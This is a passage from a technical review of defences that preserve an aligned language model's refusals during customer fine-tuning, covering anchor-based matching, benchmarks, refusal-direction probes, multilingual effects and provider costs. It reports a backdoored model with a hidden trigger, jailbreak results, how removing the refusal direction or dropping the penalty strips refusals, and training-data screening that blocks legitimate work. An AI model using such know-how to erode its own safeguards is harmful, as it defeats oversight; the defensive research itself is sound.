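| Fang and colleagues | Written by the aligned model | BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, WildGuard, WildJailbreak | None |

The evidence that ten anchors, or even one, can be enough comes entirely from tests whose prompts were drawn from the same source as the anchors. Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment three times with randomly drawn anchors, and a single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%.

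The best evidence for harmful uploads comes from DER, which kept attack success low even though its three data sources were all different. The SafeAnchor result is less independent than it appears in the table, because failures on HarmBench requests trigger the method's repair step.

LwF on harmless data is the most extreme case of carry-over, because its anchors came from the task data and had almost no overlap with harmful requests (the total variation distance was essentially 1).

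### Three more benchmarks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested their final models on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the toxic part of OR-Bench as well as on HarmBench. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Logit matching | Supervised replay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: AdvBench | 35.8 | 66.3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral: JailbreakBench | 41.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
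| Mistral: OR-Bench-toxic | 43.1 | 75.8 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama: AdvBench | 1.2 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama: JailbreakBench | 3.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama: OR-Bench-toxic | 4.1 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The results for plain fine-tuning and the combination are averages over six task orders, and those for the other two methods are averages over three, so small differences between columns mean little. Logit matching ended slightly below the original model on every benchmark. On requests from sources not used in the buffer, it prevented all of the average damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

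The combination on Llama is the only defended result above the original model, at 4.7% compared with 4.1% on OR-Bench-toxic. This difference could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across task orders is 0.8 points.

The benchmarks are less varied than one would expect from how many there are. All of them contain fixed requests in English, and the same classifier, trained on HarmBench answers, judged every result. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not try attacks that adapt to the model.

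### A shared refusal mechanism

The carry-over from anchors to other harmful requests would be easier to explain if aligned models refused all kinds of harmful request through much the same internal mechanism. Fine-tuning would then damage refusals by disturbing that mechanism, and matching on a few anchors could preserve it. Lu and colleagues explain their use of a single anchor this way, because the aligned model's final hidden states for harmful requests lie close together.

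Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's measurements allow a partial test. They took the difference between the average hidden states for 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, which researchers call the refusal direction. They then compared its angle with the original model's (a cosine of 1 means no rotation) and removed it from the model's activations to see what share of refusals disappeared:

| | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: refusals removed | Llama: cosine | Llama: refusals removed |
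|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 42% | 1.00 | 69% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.74 | −29% | 0.89 | 65% |
| Logit matching | 0.98 | 32% | 1.00 | 71% |
| Supervised replay | 0.72 | 19% | 0.83 | 6% |
| Both | 0.96 | 30% | 0.99 | 54% |

A negative figure means that refusals increased. Each percentage is relative to the model's own refusal rate. Mistral's rate was only 15% after plain fine-tuning, so its percentage is unreliable.

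The logit-matching row fits the idea of a shared mechanism well. Matching on WildJailbreak kept the direction almost unchanged, even though the prompts used to find it came from OR-Bench and XSTest, not from the buffer. The penalty evidently preserved internal states on prompts it was never applied to.

Supervised replay does not fit a simple version of the idea. It rotated the direction at least as far as plain fine-tuning did, but left the models much safer. On Llama, removing the direction left nearly all refusals in place. The model may have learned to refuse through another direction, or at a layer that the researchers did not examine. Even in the original Mistral, removing the direction eliminated fewer than half of the refusals.

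In *RefusalGuard*, by contrast, a method that preserves the geometry of refusal kept models much safer during fine-tuning on GSM8K than ordinary LoRA training did. The two results are compatible if a model can keep refusing either by preserving its existing refusal mechanism, as matching does, or by building a new one. A provider cannot rely on the refusal direction instead of testing the model's answers.

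Cao and colleagues give more detailed evidence on where the damage occurs. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states) to separate harmful from harmless requests in the aligned model. They applied the same probes to 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

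The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template (the fixed markers between the request and the answer), where the model computes the first token of its answer. Models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% for the others. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama3-8B, which still distinguished harmful from harmless requests after benign fine-tuning but had become more likely to comply.

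This fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which benign fine-tuning breaks the step from detecting harm to refusing. That step happens at the same position for every request, and a penalty on the first answer token acts directly on it, which helps explain why a small anchor set can work. However, Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and their probes were weaker on requests from other sources. For those sources, the fine-tuned models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request.

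Their results also suggest that a shared mechanism can fail for some harmful requests and not for others. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed tools for scraping email addresses but still refused to explain how to steal personal information. On a scale where the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the first request's score at the end of the template fell from 0.65 to 0.01, while the second's went from 0.97 to 0.99.

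### Requests that a model forgets first

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences among a provider's own alignment examples. They fine-tuned an aligned model on data that included harmful answers and counted how often each example was forgotten, meaning that the model's answer switched from safe to harmful. Adding 10 or 20% harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples compared with harmless SST2 data. Many of the same examples were forgotten at every ratio and on different tasks. The groups they identified with a Llama model were also useful for training Qwen2.5-7B.

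The vulnerable examples were often underrepresented in the alignment data, and the model's loss on them was more sensitive to changes in the weights. Chen, Han and colleagues grouped examples by whether the model forgot them, not by subject, so the study doesn't show whether, for example, fraud is more vulnerable than violence. The matching studies don't show this either, because they mostly report averages over whole benchmarks, which can hide a serious gap in one category. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 requests spread evenly over 14 categories. Its harmful score is 2%, but if all 20 failures are in one category, the failure rate there is 28%.

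To use the finding, Chen, Han and colleagues changed the original alignment training to concentrate on whichever group was doing worse, and applied small adversarial changes to the weights during training. This lowered the harmful score after fine-tuning on SST2 with 10% harmful data from 32.9% to 20.0%. The score was 29.3% when they trained on only the easily forgotten examples and 34.0% when they trained on only the other group, so the easily forgotten examples were more useful but not sufficient.

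A provider could choose anchors in a similar way, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on Alpaca with some harmful data and recording which candidate requests it stops refusing. This trial run seems necessary because Cao and colleagues found that the aligned model's probe scores did little to predict which requests it would later stop refusing. Picking the requests that look borderline before fine-tuning would probably miss many of these. Nobody has tested a matching penalty with anchors chosen through a trial run.

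### Other languages

A safety test in English can miss damage from fine-tuning, whatever anchors the provider used. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, but training it in languages other than English generally reduced its compliance with harmful requests in English.

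Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether SafeGrad's protection carries over between languages. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. The anchors were 47 of the model's own refusals. An automatic classifier flagged unsafe answers to 291 harmful requests in each language, with these results over three seeds:

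| Language | Anchors | Flagged before (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (points) | SafeGrad (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 6.9 | +0.9 | −2.9 |
| Korean | 13 | 5.2 | +12.7 | +4.4 |
| Chinese | 16 | 8.6 | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Swahili | 0 | 6.2 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

Whether a language has its own anchors doesn't by itself determine how well SafeGrad protects it. Korean had anchors but remained less safe than before fine-tuning. Swahili had none, yet its refusals ended 4.6 points above their original level with SafeGrad, compared with a 9.3-point drop after ordinary fine-tuning.

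The remaining Korean rise may also be smaller than it looks. Native Korean speakers who read the answers without knowing which model wrote them confirmed that ordinary fine-tuning had made the model less safe, but the rise they found was only about 40 to 75% of the classifier's figure. With SafeGrad, the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the classifier flagged also rose by 3.3 points. If the classifier was reacting to the new style of answer, only about 1 point of the 4.4-point rise is a real loss of safety.

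Research on internal mechanisms gives some reason to expect matching to carry over between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction derived from English prompts made models much more compliant in every safety-aligned language tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) qualifies this result, finding that directions from fully or partially aligned languages worked broadly, but those from badly aligned languages did not reliably change refusals in any language.

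Studies of safety training also disagree about how well it transfers across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that multilingual safety training improved safety in languages absent from the data almost as much as in those included. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in high-resource languages alone did not reliably improve safety in other languages. Training on several languages in the first study may have made what the model learned less dependent on any one of them. A provider serving many languages therefore has reason to include several in the anchor set, but matching will not help in a language where the aligned model complies with harmful requests, as many models do in Yoruba.

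### Jailbreaks and perturbed anchors

Disguised requests pose a similar problem. Lu and colleagues state that their method does not directly address jailbreaks at the time of use. Their closest test used a backdoor. When they trained a model with a hidden trigger, 65.7% of its answers to requests containing the trigger were harmful, compared with 4.7% when they anchored the final hidden states. If none of the anchors contained the trigger, the protection carried over to a form of request outside the anchor set.

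Fang and colleagues tested requests from WildJailbreak, which includes disguised ones. Fine-tuning Llama3 on GSM8K raised the harmful score on this set from 10.5% to 22.9%. GR-SAP brought it below 1%, probably mostly because of its revised refusals.

A provider can also try to make each anchor cover more than one exact text. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, does this with an adversarial inner loop. Projected gradient descent searches within a small radius of each anchor for the perturbation that maximizes the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of the frozen aligned model. The training step then reduces the divergence at that point, so the penalty covers a neighbourhood around each anchor.

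The target of the search matters. Vaccine, an earlier defence, perturbs the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) in the direction that increases the task loss. With harmless data, this direction has no necessary connection to safety, and Vaccine made matters worse:

| Attack success (%) | Medical data | Finance data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 | 81 |
| Vaccine | 99 | 94 |
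| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The original model's rate was 4.5%, and the new method also gave 2.5% on code. The new method also applies a second penalty to hidden states in the most vulnerable layers, so these results don't show how much the perturbations contributed. Small perturbations probably cover rewordings better than requests in a new language or for a new kind of harm, which may lie well outside the radius around any anchor. Training on the same anchors with and without the inner loop, then testing on requests from another source, would show whether the wider coverage extends to those requests.

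## What a fine-tuning provider must hold and pay for

A provider that wants its anchors to cover several languages and many kinds of harm has to collect them, check them and keep them up to date. How much work this involves depends mainly on where the anchors come from:

| | Customer's task data | Stored harmful requests | Generic instruction data | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | In every run | In every run, or stored logits | To write answers, or for a KL penalty | To write prompts and answers |
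| Harmful prompts | None for a KL penalty; once per model for PACT | About 10 to 500 | None | The model writes them |
| Completions | Customer's answers | Refusals | Dataset's answers or the reference model's | Reference model's answers |
| Benign look-alikes | None | Advisable | None | Advisable |
| Misaligned models | None | None | Three, for ranking examples | None |
| Guard model | None | Useful for checking the reference model | None | To find unsafe answers for revision |

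Whichever anchors a provider uses, it needs harmful requests to test the finished model and harmless prompts that resemble them to measure over-refusal. Using the customer's own data as anchors therefore saves less money than it appears to in the table, where it looks like the cheapest choice.

Deliberately misaligned models are the most awkward item to hold. Kaczér and colleagues warn that the data used to train them could help attackers learn which training examples do the most damage. Attackers could also reverse the ranking method to search for those examples. A provider would therefore have to restrict access to the models, their training data and the scores. Random instruction data reduced misalignment nearly as much and don't create this problem.

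### The data that researchers assume a provider has

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing defences, states that platforms fully control their alignment data and can keep a private set of harmful prompts. Other researchers make similar assumptions, but their methods need different amounts of data.

For SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues assume the provider has only a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers. *Antidote* repairs a model after fine-tuning by removing the weights that matter most for harmful answers, so it also needs examples of such answers. Huang and colleagues used 2,000 of these, plus 5,000 examples with safe answers to align the model initially. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) assume the provider has both kinds of data and full control of the fine-tuning. They also change the alignment training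 to make refusals harder to remove.

Harmful answers are riskier to store than harmful requests, because a leak could expose usable instructions. Distribution matching on stored requests doesn't need them.

Some experiments make these assumptions true by design. Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, so they had its alignment data. They also drew the provider's safety and harmful data, the customer's harmful data and the test requests from BeaverTails, although the two harmful training sets contained different examples. A real provider cannot expect its stored examples to resemble an attacker's so closely.

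A closed provider such as OpenAI or Amazon owns its alignment data and can pick anchors from the requests its model learned to refuse. Someone adapting an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has the reference model but usually not the alignment data. Public safety datasets are a risky substitute because some of their answers are not refusals.

Lacking the original alignment data matters less for distribution matching than for supervised replay, because the reference model supplies the target. The person adapting the model only needs prompts that the reference model already handles well, with reasonable completions. SafeGrad's results support this, since Yi and colleagues started from released chat models and used none of that data.

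### Storing the reference model's outputs

A frozen model gives the same logits for the same text every time, so a provider can compute them once and store them. For 500 anchors of 200 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per value, the full logits take

500 × 200 × 128,000 × 2 bytes = 25.6 GB

This is more than the roughly 16 GB that a model with 8 billion parameters takes at the same precision. But the logits can stay on disk, while a second model would occupy GPU memory for the whole run. There are also ways to store less:

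| Stored for each of the 500 anchors | Size |
|---|---|
| All logits | 25.6 GB |
| Final hidden states, 4,096 values per token | 0.8 GB |
| The 100 most likely tokens at each position | 0.06 GB |
| All logits, first answer token only | 0.13 GB |

Hidden states are the best replacement for full logits, because multiplying them by the reference model's output layer recovers the logits. LoRA usually leaves that layer unchanged, so the provider already has it. Storing only the most likely tokens loses little with forward KL, which gives very unlikely tokens almost no weight, but it would not work for squared error on the logits, which counts every token equally.

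Storing the aligned model's logits makes little sense when the anchors are the customer's own data. The logits for 5,400 examples of 200 tokens would take about 276 GB and would be useful for only one job. With LoRA, it is simpler to compute them during training by switching off the added weights.

This shortcut can fail when a customer fine-tunes a model that has already been fine-tuned, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes as an option. If the provider has merged the first job's changes into the model, switching off the second job's weights restores the model from the first job, not the original aligned model. The reference model would then change with each job, as in SafeAnchor. The provider can avoid this by keeping each job's added weights separate or by storing the original model's outputs.

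### Computing costs

Yi and colleagues measure cost in GB-hours, the GPU memory that a job occupies multiplied by its running time. For a run of 1,000 steps they report:

| Method | GB-hours | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.32 | 1.0 |
| SafeGrad, fixed refusals | 14.43 | 2.0 |
| Lisa | 18.31 | 2.5 |
| SafeGrad, KL penalty | 27.71 | 3.8 |

Training on fixed refusals doubles the training compute because each step also includes a batch of anchor prompts. Using the KL penalty instead nearly doubles it again, and Yi and colleagues attribute this second increase mainly to the separate reference model.

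Much of that second increase looks avoidable. The reference model only does forward passes, which should lengthen each step by a quarter at most, so memory use must have grown by more than half. SafeGrad trains with LoRA, so a provider could switch off the added weights instead of keeping a second copy of the model. Yi and colleagues recommend the version with fixed refusals when computing power is limited. But that version left more than twice as many harmful answers as the KL version, so a provider should first try to reduce the resources the KL version needs.

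A KL penalty on the customer's data adds no extra batch, and Kaczér and colleagues call its overhead negligible. Elsewhere they assume that training on an example takes nine times as much computing as a forward pass, which would put the overhead at about 11%.

Interleaving increases training compute in proportion to the extra data, or by about 5% for the amount that Kaczér and colleagues recommend. Selecting the examples by perplexity gap also requires compute, but only once. In their example with a 7-billion-parameter model, three misaligned models and the aligned model score 10,000 candidates. This takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 customer jobs of 6,000 examples each.

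The estimate excludes training the three misaligned models. If each takes as long as a customer's job, or 0.8 GPU-hours, they add 2.4 GPU-hours, for a total of 3.1. Spread over 100 jobs, this adds only about 4% to the compute for each. For someone who adapts a model once, the total is almost four times the compute of the job itself, so a random sample would make more sense.

### What commercial services disclose

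Amazon comes closest to offering an anchor set. On December 2, 2025, AWS made generally available a service for building models from Amazon's Nova series (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can mix their own examples with data that Amazon used to fine-tune Nova, according to the service's documentation (AWS, *Supervised Fine-Tuning*). One category of that data, "rai" (responsible AI), covers safety.

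The customer sets the proportions of the data mixture. In the example settings for Nova 1.0 text models, half of the mixture is customer data, and 1% of the other half is responsible-AI data. If the percentages count examples, there is one safety example for every 100 customer examples, which corresponds to λ = 0.01. GR-SAP used about ten times as much. AWS does not state who wrote the answers in the responsible-AI data or how many of them are refusals. Unless the Nova model wrote the answers, this is supervised replay, not distribution matching.

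AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to fine-tune the final, safety-trained model on their data alone. For those who also want to preserve general abilities, it recommends mixing in Nova data and starting from a checkpoint from before safety training. A penalty that used this checkpoint as its reference would keep the model close to one that never learned to refuse, so the reference would have to be the final Nova model. Because training would start from a different model, switching off the LoRA weights would not recover that reference, and the penalty would already be large at the first step.

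AWS also says it uses "a robust adaptation method" to minimize changes to the base model's protections. It gives no details, so this could be an anchoring penalty, a limit on which weights can change, or something else.

After each supervised fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, such as self-harm instructions, threats and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. Separate thresholds keep a good average from hiding a weakness in one category. The customer learns which categories failed and can add training data to address them. All 13 categories concern harmful output, so the tests would not detect a model that refuses too much.

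OpenAI also seems to screen uploaded training files. Between August and October 2025, users of its developer forum reported that the company had rejected their files as unsafe, in one case after the file had passed OpenAI's public moderation tool.

Microsoft documents both kinds of check for its Azure service. As of March 2025, Microsoft screened the training data and stopped the job if it found harmful content above a set severity, then tested the finished model before making it available. Customers can also pause a job and deploy the partly trained model, but only after Microsoft evaluates its safety.

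Screening training data can block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for a way to adjust the checks because they had flagged violent examples that a classifier needed to learn from. The job failed even though the organization already had permission to change its content filters. Unlike screening, anchoring can reduce the harm from such data without excluding it.

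None of these documents from the three companies describes an anchoring penalty, though they may use one without disclosing it. Testing and screening don't replace a penalty, because screening cannot catch the damage from training on harmless data such as Alpaca, and testing detects it only after the customer has paid for the training. Testing would still be necessary with a penalty.

### When customers control the loss or hold the weights

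A penalty protects a service only while the provider controls the training code, because a customer who controls the loss can set λ to zero. Yi and colleagues assume that the provider hosts the finished model, while Nguyen and colleagues assume that it releases the model to the customer. If the release includes the weights, even a perfect anchor set protects the model only until someone trains it again without the penalty.

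Customers who want to keep the refusals can compute the reference logits and use any penalty they like if the model is open-weight. On a closed service they can usually change only the data, which still allows interleaving. OpenAI explains how to collect a larger model's answers and train a smaller model on them. Using the same model for both steps would be on-policy interleaving, and the customer would not need access to the training code. However, the service's screening of uploaded data might reject harmful requests even when each is paired with a refusal, which would limit customers to milder anchors.

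Yi and colleagues place responsibility for safety squarely on the provider, which could face legal liability. But AWS's documentation calls safety a shared responsibility and requires customers to test their own applications and decide whether the results are good enough. Customers need to know which protections the provider applied during training to make that decision, so a vague description of the method makes it harder.

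### Keeping anchors up to date

Stored logits describe one version of a model. If the provider updates the aligned model but not the logits, training will pull every customer's model towards the old version. This will cause no visible error as long as the vocabulary stays the same. If the penalty is above zero by more than rounding error before the first training step, the logits are probably out of date.

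Recomputing the logits for 500 anchors would take about half a minute at the speed Kaczér and colleagues estimate for scoring candidates. The provider also has to repeat any other step that depended on the old model, which may take longer. It must check again which anchor prompts the new model handles well, and have that model rewrite any self-answered or synthetic data. It also needs new safety tokens if it uses PACT, or new misaligned models if it uses perplexity-gap selection.

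A change in content policy is harder to handle. Suppose a provider wants its models to answer some medical questions they used to refuse. Fresh logits from the same aligned model would still preserve the refusals. The provider must either retrain the aligned model first or use supervised replay with new answers for the affected prompts. It must also remove stored refusals on the same subject.

Written guidance can become outdated too. OpenAI's advice on passing its safety checks links to a May 2024 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, but the GPT-4.1 models that customers can fine-tune date from April 2025. Customers who base their refusals on the older text may teach a model rules that OpenAI has since changed.

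Some providers have several policies at once. AWS lets approved customers relax its moderation of content such as profanity and nudity, but keeps fixed controls to protect children and privacy. It suggests that these customers adjust the share of responsible-AI data, which changes the amount of safety data but not the topics it covers. A provider could label its anchors by category and leave out the ones a customer doesn't need. Since matching carries over to requests outside the anchor set, the model might still refuse requests in the omitted category unless it learns otherwise from the customer's data.

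Eventually the provider retires the reference model. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform and will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027. On January 14, three months after giving notice, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and the versions customers have fine-tuned from it. Customers who move to another model can keep their anchor prompts, but they will need new reference outputs and have to check how the new model answers each prompt.
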